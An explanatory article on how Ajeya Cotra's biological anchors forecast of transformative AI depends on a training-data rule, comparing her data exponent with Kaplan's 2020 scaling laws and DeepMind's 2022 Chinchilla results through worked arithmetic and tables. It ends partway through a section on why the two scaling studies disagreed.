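# Biological anchors and the Chinchilla result: how much training data a brain-sized AI model needs

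## How does the framework turn a brain-sized model into a compute estimate?

Biological anchors is a method for forecasting when transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, might arrive. It estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then when a developer could afford that much. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, developed the method in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra quantified this effect as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, so that the economy doubles about every two and a half years instead of every 25.

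As a proxy for the date of that event, Cotra estimates the year in which someone could afford to train a single model that would have this effect once many copies of it were at work. This requires estimating how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms, and how quickly better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets would make it affordable. Her model gave a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), says this was about twenty years too late, mostly because algorithms improved much faster than Cotra assumed, though he thinks most of her other premises have held up well. The data rule is part of the estimate of training computation, which took most of Cotra's effort and accounts for most of her uncertainty.

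### Some vocabulary

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. An algorithm sets these numbers during training. For each example, it compares the network's guess with the right answer, then adjusts the parameters so that similar guesses become slightly better. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a layperson's guide to Cotra's method, calls this a brute-force and expensive alternative to ordinary programming. The developer doesn't have to know how to do the task, but does need an enormous number of examples, and each one takes processing power.

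For a language model the examples are text, which it reads in units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Its job in training is to predict the next token. Loss is the measure of how badly it predicts, so lower is better. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, an addition or a multiplication, and training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that was state of the art when Cotra was writing, has 175 billion parameters and took roughly 1e23 FLOP to train on 300 billion tokens. (1e23 is a 1 followed by 23 zeros. Each extra zero is one order of magnitude, or OOM.)

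A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, data and compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that these formulas are usually power laws. This means that each tenfold increase in compute, for example, shrinks the reducible part of the loss by the same proportion. Cotra's project depends on some regularity of this kind, because she has to extrapolate from existing models to one more than a thousand times the size of GPT-3.

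### Six anchors, three of which matter most here

Cotra takes the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and estimates training compute from it in six ways, called anchors. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation one brain performs while growing up (median about 1e28 FLOP, after adjustment). The evolution anchor starts from the computation of all animal brains since the first neurons (about 1e41 FLOP). The genome anchor starts from a model with the brain's processing speed but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes (about 3e33 FLOP). The three neural network anchors scale up an ordinary neural network until it runs at roughly the brain's speed, and differ only in how long a stretch of experience the model needs before it gets useful feedback.

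Cotra gives those three a combined 65% of the probability. The other three anchors share 25%, and the last 10% covers the possibility that training would take more compute than any anchor implies. The genome anchor also relies on a rule linking data to parameters, but its model has under a billion parameters, which is within the range researchers had already trained, so the rule is extrapolated much less.

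### The formula

For the neural network anchors, Cotra estimates

training FLOP = F × H × K·N^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. H is the number of subjective seconds in one data point. K·N^α is the number of data points, where N is the number of parameters. The product of the three is the compute estimate in FLOP, because the seconds and data points cancel.

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for reading is about three or four words. The unit keeps fast hardware from confusing the comparison. In its 2022 visual summary of the report, the research group Epoch AI repeats Cotra's example of a model that runs on a thousand times as many FLOP per second as the brain but also reads three or four thousand words per second. That model does the same amount of computation per subjective second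 as a person. By Cotra's conversion, GPT-3's 300 billion tokens come to about 100 billion subjective seconds, or 3,000 years of reading.

Her central value for F is 1e16. She starts from her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate of about 1e15 FLOP per second for the brain and multiplies it by ten, because she thinks human engineers' designs are usually less efficient than evolution's.

N then follows from F. In the usual kinds of network, each parameter accounts for between 1 and 100 FLOP every time the network processes an input (a "forward pass"). A model working at human speed would need between 0.1 and 10 forward passes per second, since people read a few words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. Together these ranges give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with an F of 1e16 would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Cotra leans towards the lower parameter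 counts because she expects developers to use fewer parameters so that they need less data. For simplicity, she shifts her whole distribution for F down by 1.5 OOM, a factor of about 30. The resulting distribution for N centres on 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

H, the effective horizon length, is the least intuitive input. In Filan's interview, Cotra explains it in terms of what counts as one data point. A language model gets feedback immediately after predicting each word. A model learning the strategy game StarCraft might play for ten minutes before getting feedback on whether it won, and a student might work on a maths problem for an hour before checking the answer. At the far end, an animal lives for years before it either reproduces or fails to. The longer the wait for feedback, the more computation each data point takes. Karnofsky says that a million tries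 at an hour-long task cost far more than a million tries at a one-second task.

Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty. She considers values from one subjective second to multiple subjective years plausible. The low end is close to the shortest-horizon problems of 2020, and the high end is in line with the generation times over which evolution selected for learning ability. She divides this range into three bands of three orders of magnitude each and treats each band as a separate hypothesis, which is why there are three neural network anchors.

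The last factor, K·N^α, is the data rule. The data exponent α controls how fast the need for data grows with the size of the model. At α = 1, a model with twice the parameters needs twice the data; at α = 0.8, it needs about 1.74 times as much. The coefficient K sets the overall level. Cotra's point estimates are about 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, drawn from learning theory and from experiments on models of the time. The formula has no separate terms for repeated passes over the same data or for the cost of acquiring data. Rohin Shah points out, in a summary posted under *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), that Cotra includes repeated passes in her uncertainty about K and assumes the cost of acquiring data is negligible compared with the cost of computing on it.

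Cotra gives the example of a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumes a model between a bee brain and a mouse brain in size, with 3e9 parameters, an F of 1e11, and a horizon (H) of one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds. The data rule gives 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8, or about 6.5e10 data points. Multiplying by F and H gives 2e25 FLOP, which would have cost $200 million at her price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar. (Her printed expression has 1e11 where the parameter count should be, but her stated total is the one for 3e9.) She concludes that it is no surprise nobody had trained such a model.

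### What comes out

The same multiplication at brain scale, with a probability distribution in place of each single number, produces the estimates below.

| | Short horizon | Medium horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of H, in subjective seconds | 1 to 1e3 | 1e3 to 1e6 | 1e6 to 1e9 |
| Median H | about 32 seconds | about 8.8 hours | about 1 year |
| Median training FLOP, Cotra | 1e31 | 3e34 | 1e38 |
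| Median training FLOP, Epoch AI | 1e32 | 3e34 | 1e37 |
| Weight, Cotra | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Weight, Epoch AI | 15% | 30% | 20% |

The two sets of medians agree in the middle and differ by a factor of ten at each end. Neither set has quite the spacing the formula implies. F and the data rule are the same in all three columns, and the median horizon rises by three orders of magnitude from one column to the next, so median compute should rise by about three as well. It rises by 3.5 in Cotra's figures and 2.5 in Epoch AI's. Shah reports that Cotra's distributions centre on H × 1e30 FLOP, or roughly 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37. Those figures have the right spacing and fall between the two published sets, so they are probably the safest to use. The overall range is so wide that a factor of three or ten in a quoted median hardly matters for the date.

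It matters more for anyone who wants to know how much data Cotra assumed. With F at 1e16, a centre of H × 1e30 FLOP corresponds to 1e14 data points, or about one for every three parameters. Shah also tried multiplying the medians of the inputs and got 1e13 data points and H × 1e29 FLOP; he suspects the gap arises because Cotra computed with full distributions. Putting Cotra's point estimates for K and α into the rule at 3e14 parameters gives about 6.5e14 data points, roughly two per parameter, and H × 6.5e30 FLOP. All three estimates are fair readings of the same report, and the highest is 65 times the lowest. A newer data rule will therefore look like a drastic correction or a fairly modest one, depending on which estimate it replaces.

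### Why the data rule carries so much weight

Cotra estimates F from the brain, derives N from F, and then estimates how much data a model with N parameters needs. N is already fixed at that last step, so any change to the data estimate changes training compute by the same factor. If a model with 3e14 parameters needs ten times as many data points as she thought, the training run takes ten times as much compute, whether the horizon is short, medium or long.

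A company planning a real training run has to split a fixed budget between a bigger model and more data. If it learns that its models have had too little data, it can train a smaller model on more text at the same total cost. The Chinchilla law, DeepMind's 2022 finding that data should grow in proportion to model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter, is a rule for making that split. In Cotra's framework the model can't shrink, so the same finding raises the compute estimate. This is why Jacob Hilton, in *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, describes the scaling of optimal model size with compute as a key input to the framework.

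The effect of changing the exponent α depends on whether K changes too. At 3e14 parameters, raising α by 0.1 while holding K fixed multiplies the data, and so the compute, by about 28. But anyone refitting the rule would adjust K so that it still gave a sensible answer for models people have actually trained. If the rule must give the same answer as before at the size of GPT-3, the extra 0.1 applies over only about three OOM of extrapolation and roughly doubles the compute. Most of the risk of error then comes from the estimate of how much data is needed at sizes already trained, which experiments can check, and less comes from the exponent.

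The exponent α also affects how much an error in the estimate of the brain's computing power changes the training compute estimate. A higher F means more computation per subjective second and more parameters, which in turn require more data. Raising F by one OOM therefore adds 1 + α OOM to training compute. With Cotra's exponent this is 1.8 OOM, which she rounds to about 2, and it is exactly 2 if data grows in proportion to parameters. In Filan's interview, she names the brain's computing power as the most important number in the model and horizon length as the second most important.

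The horizon bands span nine orders of magnitude, and Cotra's overall distribution for training compute spans about 22, so even a hundredfold change in data per parameter is modest by comparison. But an error in the data rule moves all three neural network anchors in the same direction, and with them most of the probability in the forecast, whereas uncertainty about the horizon widens the estimate in both directions.

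## Where did the report's rule for training data come from?

The rule came mainly from a set of experiments at OpenAI. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported them six months before Cotra's draft, and Cotra has since written that her exponent of 0.8 rests "significantly" on the results. She knew the work well. Kaplan and colleagues thank her for discussions and feedback, and one of them, Dario Amodei, was one of the two technical advisers whose conversations with Open Philanthropy led to her report.

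"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" contains two rules for how training data should grow with model size, N, and they are easy to confuse. To keep a model from overfitting, data should grow as N^0.74. To get the lowest loss from a fixed compute budget, data should grow much more slowly, as about N^0.37. Cotra's exponent of 0.8 is close to the one in the overfitting rule.

### What Kaplan and colleagues measured

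"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" describes experiments that trained Transformers, the type of network GPT-3 is, to predict the next token in text from 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The full collection holds about 23 billion tokens. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the tables that turn tokens into numbers, which were left out because the trends are cleaner without them. The training sets ranged from 22 million tokens to the full collection. A standard run made 250,000 updates to the parameters with about half a million tokens in each, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes over the full collection.

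Kaplan and colleagues found that loss followed a power law in each of three cases. With plenty of data, loss fell with the number of parameters, N, as N^-0.076, so doubling the parameters cut it by about 5%. With a large model and limited data, it fell with the amount of data, D, as D^-0.095. With limited compute and the best model size for each budget, it fell with compute, C, as C^-0.050, so using ten times as much compute cut it by about 11%. They saw no sign of the trends departing from power laws over more than six orders of magnitude.

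### How much data prevents overfitting

A model overfits when it learns the peculiarities of its own training text and so does worse on new text. A big model with little data is the most prone to this. To find out how much data is enough, Kaplan and colleagues fitted one formula to runs in which they varied both quantities:

L = [(N_c/N)^0.74 + D_c/D]^0.103

N_c and D_c are fitted constants, equal to 6.4e13 parameters and 1.8e13 tokens. The first term inside the brackets shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. If a developer keeps enlarging the model without adding data, the data term eventually makes up nearly all of the sum, and extra parameters stop helping. The penalty depends only on the ratio of the two terms, which is proportional to N^0.74/D. Keeping the penalty constant therefore requires increasing data in proportion to N^0.74, or about five times as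 much data for a model eight times the size.

The coefficient depends on how large a penalty one is prepared to accept. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that runs differing only in their random starting point ended up with losses about 0.02 apart, so they treated anything smaller as negligible. Capping the penalty at 2% in the formula above means keeping the data term to about a fifth of the size term, and this gives their rule:

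D ≥ 5,000·N^0.74

For a model with a billion parameters, the rule requires 23 billion tokens, almost exactly the size of their dataset. This matches their results, in which smaller models hardly overfitted and the largest ones overfitted mildly.

The rule is a limited guide to training compute. D here is the amount of distinct text, whereas compute depends on all the text a model processes, including repeats. Kaplan and colleagues also warn that following the rule "does not typically represent maximally compute-efficient training". In every run, they limited overfitting by switching off a random 10% of the network's units during training, and they didn't check whether a different setting would reduce the need for data. The formula also fitted badly for their smallest training set, which had about 20 million tokens.

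The exponent is also less precise than its two decimal places suggest. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" got 0.74 by fitting model size and data together. Dividing the exponents from the separate fits, 0.076 by 0.095, gives 0.80, so the same experiments can produce either value depending on how they are fitted. Cotra's central value is exactly 0.8, though this may be a coincidence, since she had other evidence to combine with the paper's.

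### How much data makes the best use of compute

For a fixed amount of compute, a bigger model has to train on fewer tokens because it uses more compute per token. Kaplan and colleagues found that, to get the lowest loss from a given amount of compute C, model size N should grow as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about five times as large on only about twice as much text. Since C grows as N^(1/0.73), data grows as N^(0.27/0.73), or N^0.37.

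Data grows so slowly because, in their runs, larger models learned more from each token. The most efficient use of compute was to train a very large model and stop early, when its loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually have reached. Researchers at the time usually trained until the loss had nearly stopped falling. Kaplan and colleagues calculate that stopping at 10% above the final level, rather than 2%, reaches the same loss with 2.7 times the parameters, about an eighth of the updates and 65% less compute.

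DeepMind's 2022 experiments showed that this allocation gives far too little of the budget to data. But Kaplan and colleagues had already found a problem with extending it to larger models. Along their compute-optimal path, data grows as about C^0.26 (they give both 0.26 and 0.27), but it would have to grow as C^0.54 to keep overfitting in check. A large enough model would therefore run short of data even if it never saw the same text twice. At some point, the loss they predicted from compute would be lower than the loss they thought that much data could support.

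They put this point at about 1e12 parameters and 1e12 tokens, give or take an order of magnitude, and wrote that their laws must break down there or earlier. They thought it was still many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3, which OpenAI announced later that year, had about a sixth of that number of parameters. Cotra's central brain-sized model has 3e14 parameters, 300 times the number at this point.

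### Cotra's rule beside the two relations

Cotra uses the rule 1,700·N^0.8 in a worked example. The figures below compare it directly with both relations by extending each formula to three model sizes.

| Parameters | Avoiding overfitting, 5,000·N^0.74 | Kaplan's compute-optimal path | Cotra's example, 1,700·N^0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e9 | 2.3e10 | 1.8e10 | 2.7e10 |
| 1.75e11 (GPT-3) | 1.0e12 | 1.2e11 | 1.7e12 |
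| 3e14 (brain-sized) | 2.6e14 | 1.9e12 | 6.5e14 |

Kaplan's figures are in tokens and Cotra's are in data points. For a language model, a data point is roughly one token. If a data point is one subjective second of reading, it is about three tokens, which makes little difference to the comparison.

At a billion parameters, near the top of the range Kaplan and colleagues tested, all three rules give about 20 billion tokens, so a reader looking only at models of that size could easily mistake the two relations for one. At brain size, the two relations differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and Cotra's rule is within a factor of three of the overfitting rule.

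This was a sensible choice, since Cotra fixes the size of the model first and so has no compute budget to divide between model size and data. Using the compute-optimal path would also have meant extrapolating well past the point where its discoverers expected it to fail. If she had used it, a brain-sized model would have needed about 2 trillion data points, about one-fiftieth of the number her compute medians imply on average, and the neural network anchors would have required correspondingly less compute.

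The later correction raises Cotra's exponent from 0.8 to 1. Someone who thinks she used the compute-optimal path will expect it to rise from 0.37, and will greatly overestimate how much of her forecast has to change.

### Learning theory and earlier training runs

According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra determined data requirements from a mix of machine learning theory and empirical considerations. The theory mostly points to an exponent of 1, meaning that a model with twice as many parameters needs twice as much data. A rough intuition is that each parameter is an unknown, and each data point helps determine the unknowns' values. Fitting a straight line takes at least two points, and fitting a curve with ten adjustable numbers takes at least ten.

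*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, an Epoch AI researcher's look back at this part of Cotra's framework, lists several more careful versions of the argument. Bounds from statistical learning theory and some theoretical models of scaling laws suggest that data should grow in proportion to model size. Mathematicians have proved this for perceptrons, the simplest neural networks, which have a single layer. For some other simple cases, such as networks with two layers, they have shown that error falls with the square root of the number of parameters and with the square root of the amount of data. If both hold, the most efficient way to reduce error is to increase parameters and data in proportion, so the exponent is again 1.

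The same researcher concedes that other theoretical analyses give different answers, and that experts dispute whether classical learning theory applies to deep networks. The measurements are also inconclusive, and one commenter took the published exponents to range from about 0.3 to 1.6. The researcher replied that the measurements were noisy enough, and the theory convincing enough, that the chance of the exponent being 1 was still above 50%. The researcher based this estimate partly on DeepMind's result for language, which Cotra didn't have in 2020.

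She had conflicting measurements. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.74, but they point out that the work most similar to their own, by Hestness and colleagues in 2017, had found data needs growing faster than model size, which means an exponent above 1. If she took 0.74 as the best measurement and moved it a little towards theory and the earlier experiments, she would have arrived at about 0.8. She may instead have taken the 0.80 from the separate fits.

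Kaplan's overfitting exponent may also be too low. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, suspects that the flaw behind Kaplan's compute-optimal result, in how the learning rate was set, also affected the experiments on limited data. Runs with little data stop earliest, and the flaw would have hurt short runs the most. Their losses would look worse than they should, and extra data would look more helpful than it is. If loss really falls more slowly than D^-0.095, dividing 0.076 by the smaller data exponent gives an overfitting exponent above 0.8. It would reach 1 if the true figure for data were also 0.076. This is conjecture, and it assumes that the flaw did not affect the 0.076, but theory also suggests a higher exponent.

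The rule also drew on results from models people had already trained. Cotra's supplementary materials include a spreadsheet of extrapolations from these models, and her report gives the amount of experience used to train several of them. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota, trained on 7,000 years of play, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, trained on 400,000 years.

Records like these are hard to turn into a data rule because the number of data points depends on the horizon. Cotra puts the horizon for OpenAI Five at about two minutes, mainly because it won through quick tactical skill more than long-range strategy. With that horizon, 7,000 years of play is 1.8 billion data points. But a typical game lasts about 20 minutes, and using the whole game as the horizon would give a tenth as many. Language models are a more reliable guide because they get feedback at every token.

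### How uncertain Cotra was about the rule

Cotra's model uses a probability distribution for the data rule. Another forecaster's replica of the model draws the exponent from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Under that distribution, there is a 16% chance that data has to grow at least in proportion to model size, and less than a 2% chance that the exponent is as low as 0.37, the slope of Kaplan's compute-optimal path. This is further evidence that Cotra wasn't relying on that path.

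When the DeepMind result came out, nostalgebraist first thought it had clear implications for Cotra's forecast. After rereading page 39 of Part 2 of her report, where she sets out the distribution, nostalgebraist called it "pretty broad", with substantial weight on linear or faster growth, and judged the result less relevant than it had seemed. If the replica is right, that weight is about one in six. So Cotra allowed for the new exponent, but thought it was probably too high.

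The exponent also accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in her estimate. In the replica, the level of the rule is set at a model of 1e12 parameters, with a median of 10^11.2 (about 160 billion) data points and a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from there to 3e14 parameters spans about 2.5 orders of magnitude, so a standard deviation of 0.2 in the exponent contributes a standard deviation of only half an order of magnitude. Combined, the two give a standard deviation of about 1.6 orders of magnitude. The rest of the variance comes from uncertainty about how much data a trillion-parameter model would need, and such a model would have been only about six times the size of the largest language model in 2020.

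### Two values for the coefficient

It is harder to say which coefficient Cotra used. The 1,700 comes from her video-game example, where she printed the wrong parameter count. As printed, her expression gives 4e26 FLOP and a cost of nearly $4 billion, almost twenty times her stated answer. The arithmetic works with the right parameter count, so the 1,700 isn't a misprint.

The replica uses a much lower coefficient. It gives 160 billion data points at 1e12 parameters, which implies a coefficient of about 40, while a coefficient of 1,700 would give nearly 7 trillion. At 3e14 parameters, the replica's rule gives 1.5e13 data points. Another reader of the report quotes a median of 2.2e13 for a transformative model, and Rohin Shah got 1e13 by multiplying the medians of Cotra's inputs. These three figures agree to within about a factor of two. A coefficient of 1,700 gives 6.5e14, roughly thirty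 times the largest of them.

One check is to work backwards from Cotra's published results. Dividing each of her compute medians by 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, and then by the median horizon for that anchor, gives the implied number of data points.

| Basis | Data points at 3e14 parameters | Per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Replica of Cotra's model | 1.5e13 | 0.05 |
| Median quoted by a reader | 2.2e13 | 0.07 |
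| Cotra's short-horizon median | 3e13 | 0.1 |
| Cotra's medium-horizon median | 1e14 | 0.3 |
| Cotra's long-horizon median | 3e14 | 1 |
| Video-game example, 1,700·N^0.8 | 6.5e14 | 2.2 |

The three medians should all imply the same number, but the numbers they imply span a factor of ten. The short-horizon number is within a factor of about two of the replica's, and the long-horizon number is within a factor of about two of the video-game example's. The medium-horizon number is between the two examples, a factor of six or seven from each. On these figures alone, neither coefficient fits better. Epoch AI's medians don't help to choose between them, since they imply the same three numbers in the opposite order.

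Scott Alexander's review of the report, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, gives the middle figure. He writes that training would take H × 1e30 FLOP, which again means 1e14 data points, though he pairs it with 1e15 parameters, whereas Cotra's distribution centres on 3e14. His compute estimates of 1e30, 1e33 and 1e36 FLOP are lower than hers because they correspond to the bottom of each horizon band. The commenter on *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* also gets 1e14 by dividing an overall median of 1e35 FLOP by 1e16 for the model's speed and 1e5 for the horizon.

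The genome anchor offers another check because it uses the same data rule at a very different model size. Its median is 3e33 FLOP for a model with 7.5e8 parameters and a horizon of about five years, which implies 1.9e9 data points. A coefficient of 40 gives 5e8, about a quarter of the implied number, and a coefficient of 1,700 gives 2.1e10, about eleven times the implied number. Epoch AI's lower median for this anchor, 1e33 FLOP, implies 6e8 data points, close to what a coefficient of 40 gives.

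Elsewhere in her report, Cotra assumes something close to the lower coefficient without naming it. She argues against the genome anchor by imagining a model that has as many parameters as a mouse's genome has bytes, also about 7.5e8, and that learns new games over an hour of play. She assumes one data point per parameter and concludes that training would cost a little over $2 million. Nobody has managed this despite various attempts, which she counts as substantial evidence against the anchor. With a coefficient of 1,700, the same model would need about 28 data points per parameter and cost some $77 million. At that price, it would be much less surprising that nobody had succeeded, and her argument would lose most of its force. A coefficient of 40 gives about 0.7 data points per parameter and leaves her argument intact.

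The lower coefficient therefore looks more like the one behind Cotra's actual model, but it doesn't explain why her neural network medians imply two to twenty times as much data as the replica. Part of the reason may be that she reduces the probability of low compute requirements, because developers have already trained models at those levels without transformative results. This adjustment raised the lifetime anchor's median from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP. A similar adjustment to the neural network anchors would put their medians above the product of the inputs. However, it should raise the short-horizon median most, since that anchor has the most probability at low levels. Epoch AI's figures have this pattern and Cotra's have the reverse, so the adjustment can't be the whole explanation.

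The amount of data used to train GPT-3 doesn't favor one coefficient over the other either. For a model of its size, a coefficient of 40 gives about 39 billion data points and 1,700 gives 1.7 trillion. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, roughly midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. The coefficients differ by about 1.6 orders of magnitude, close to the replica's standard deviation of 1.5 for the level of the rule.

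## What did the compute-optimal training results find?

The Chinchilla law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, in which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained over 400 Transformers to find out how to split a fixed compute budget between model size and data. The models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The team found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, which means a data exponent α of 1, compared with 0.37 on Kaplan's compute-optimal path.

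By then, Kaplan's advice had shaped two years of practice, with developers enlarging their models but barely changing the amount of training data. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and DeepMind's own Gopher (280 billion) were all trained on about 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) was trained on 270 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model the size of GPT-3 should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as GPT-3 was.

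### Three estimates of the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways. The simplest compares training curves. They trained models of various sizes up to 10 billion parameters, four times each, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. Then, at each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size. A power law fitted to these sizes gave N ∝ C^0.50, where N is model size and C is compute.

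"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also estimates the best model size by holding compute fixed. It uses nine compute budgets, from 6e18 to 3e21 FLOP, and trains models of many sizes at each budget, with larger models seeing fewer tokens. For each budget, the plot of loss against model size forms a valley, because the smallest models have too little capacity and the largest see too little text. The paper fits a parabola to each valley and takes its lowest point as the best size for that budget. It finds that the best size N grows with compute C as N ∝ C^0.49.

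For the last method, they fitted one formula to the final losses of all these runs:

L = E + A/N^p + B/D^q

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. A/N^p is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and B/D^q is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of text. The best fit they reported was

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

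which implies N ∝ C^0.46.

These three allocation exponents correspond to data exponents of 1.00, 1.04 and 1.17. The number of tokens the methods recommend diverges quickly as model size increases, although the exponents look close and Hoffmann and colleagues treated them as agreeing.

| Parameters | Training curves | Fixed budgets | Loss formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | 20.0 billion | 27.1 billion |
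| 10 billion | 205 billion | 220 billion | 410 billion |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 4.3 trillion | 12.0 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 26.5 trillion | 94.1 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 216 trillion | 292 trillion | 1,430 trillion |

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from the training-curve column, where the ratio stays between 20 and 22 at every model size. Under the loss formula, the ratio rises from 27 for the smallest model in the table to 143 for the largest. The figures for models with 67 billion parameters and above are extrapolations, since the largest model in the fits had 16 billion.

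The type of training text made little difference. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fixed-budget method on a different collection of web pages and on computer code from GitHub, and got allocation exponents of 0.50 for the web pages and 0.53 for the code. The code exponent implies a data exponent of about 0.89.

### Why data grows in proportion to parameters

The near-equal split follows from the loss formula in a few lines. Training costs about 6 FLOP per parameter per token: two for the forward pass (one multiplication and one addition) and four for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. So C = 6ND, and a developer who has chosen N can afford D = C/(6N) tokens. Putting that into the loss formula gives

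L = E + A/N^p + B·(6N/C)^q

As N rises, the size penalty shrinks and the data penalty grows. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that condition through by N gives

pA/N^p = qB/D^q

The left side is how fast the loss falls as the model grows by a given percentage, and the right side is how fast it falls as the data grows by the same percentage. One per cent more of either costs one per cent more compute. If the two sides differ, the developer can do better by moving some of the budget to whichever is larger. Solving for D gives

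D = (qB/pA)^(1/q) · N^(p/q)

This has the same form as Cotra's rule, D = K·N^α, with α equal to p/q. If the two penalties shrink at the same rate, p/q is 1 and data grows in proportion to parameters. If the data penalty shrinks more slowly than the size penalty, data has to grow faster than parameters. The same algebra gives the allocation exponent, a = q/(p + q), which is a half when p and q are equal.

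The number of tokens per parameter is harder to estimate than the exponent. When p = q, it equals (B/A)^(1/q). Since q is around a third, this is roughly the cube of B/A, so a 10% error in the ratio of the two coefficients changes the recommended amount of data by about a third. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that p and q are both exactly 1/3, which would leave only the coefficients to measure. Its prediction that the best model size grows as C^0.5 matches both the Chinchilla runs and Farseer, a separate collection of training runs.

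### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their prediction on a large model. For the compute that DeepMind had used to train Gopher, about 5.8e23 FLOP, their three methods gave an optimal size between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The team trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on nearly five times as much data.

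| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (harder reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, five examples given) | 24.5% | 31.5% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. On BIG-bench, it did worse than Gopher on only four tasks. A group of competitive forecasters had predicted that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%, and Chinchilla beat that score more than a year before then. It also took less compute to run than Gopher, since the compute needed to use a model depends on its size and not on how long it trained.

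Chinchilla also used a different optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), stored its parameters more precisely during training, and had a slightly different tokenizer and mix of text. When Hoffmann and colleagues tried the new optimizer and the extra precision on a model with 680 million parameters, the loss was clearly lower, so some of Chinchilla's lead probably came from these changes rather than from the split. They also warn that a model trained on more text is more likely to have already seen the test passages, so they put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench than on tests of plain text prediction.

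A smaller experiment avoids most of these problems. For a budget of 1e21 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model size of 4.68 billion parameters, and the training-curve method gives 2.86 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size with the same settings, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss. At that budget, though, the two sizes differ by less than a factor of two.

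Neither experiment shows that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio. Chinchilla's win is good evidence that Gopher was much too big for its compute budget. But according to the loss formula, the best model for that budget had 40 billion parameters and about 60 tokens per parameter, and nobody at DeepMind trained that model to compare it with Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues say they had only two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate scales. They also noticed that the best model size grew a little more slowly at high compute budgets than a power law would predict, so they thought they might still be overestimating the best size for large models.

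### Why Kaplan and colleagues got a different answer

Both groups trained Transformers to predict text, but Kaplan and colleagues got an allocation exponent of 0.73 and Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.50. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. It normally falls over the course of training, and much of the improvement in loss comes as it falls. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model, which made short runs look worse than they were. If they read off the loss after 10 billion tokens, the learning rate had hardly begun to fall, so the loss was higher than it would have been with a 10-billion-token schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues added that many of Kaplan's models had under 100 million parameters, while most of their own had over 500 million.

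This guess was reasonable but mostly wrong about the learning rate. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) rebuilt Kaplan's experiment, got close to Kaplan's result, and then removed the differences from the Chinchilla set-up one at a time. They did over 900 training runs on two collections of web text, with models from 5 million to 901 million parameters. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it, except that the last row goes back to a learning rate that doesn't decay.

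| Set-up | Allocation exponent, RefinedWeb | Allocation exponent, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up, reproduced | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Count the output layer | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Match learning-rate decay to the length of the run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
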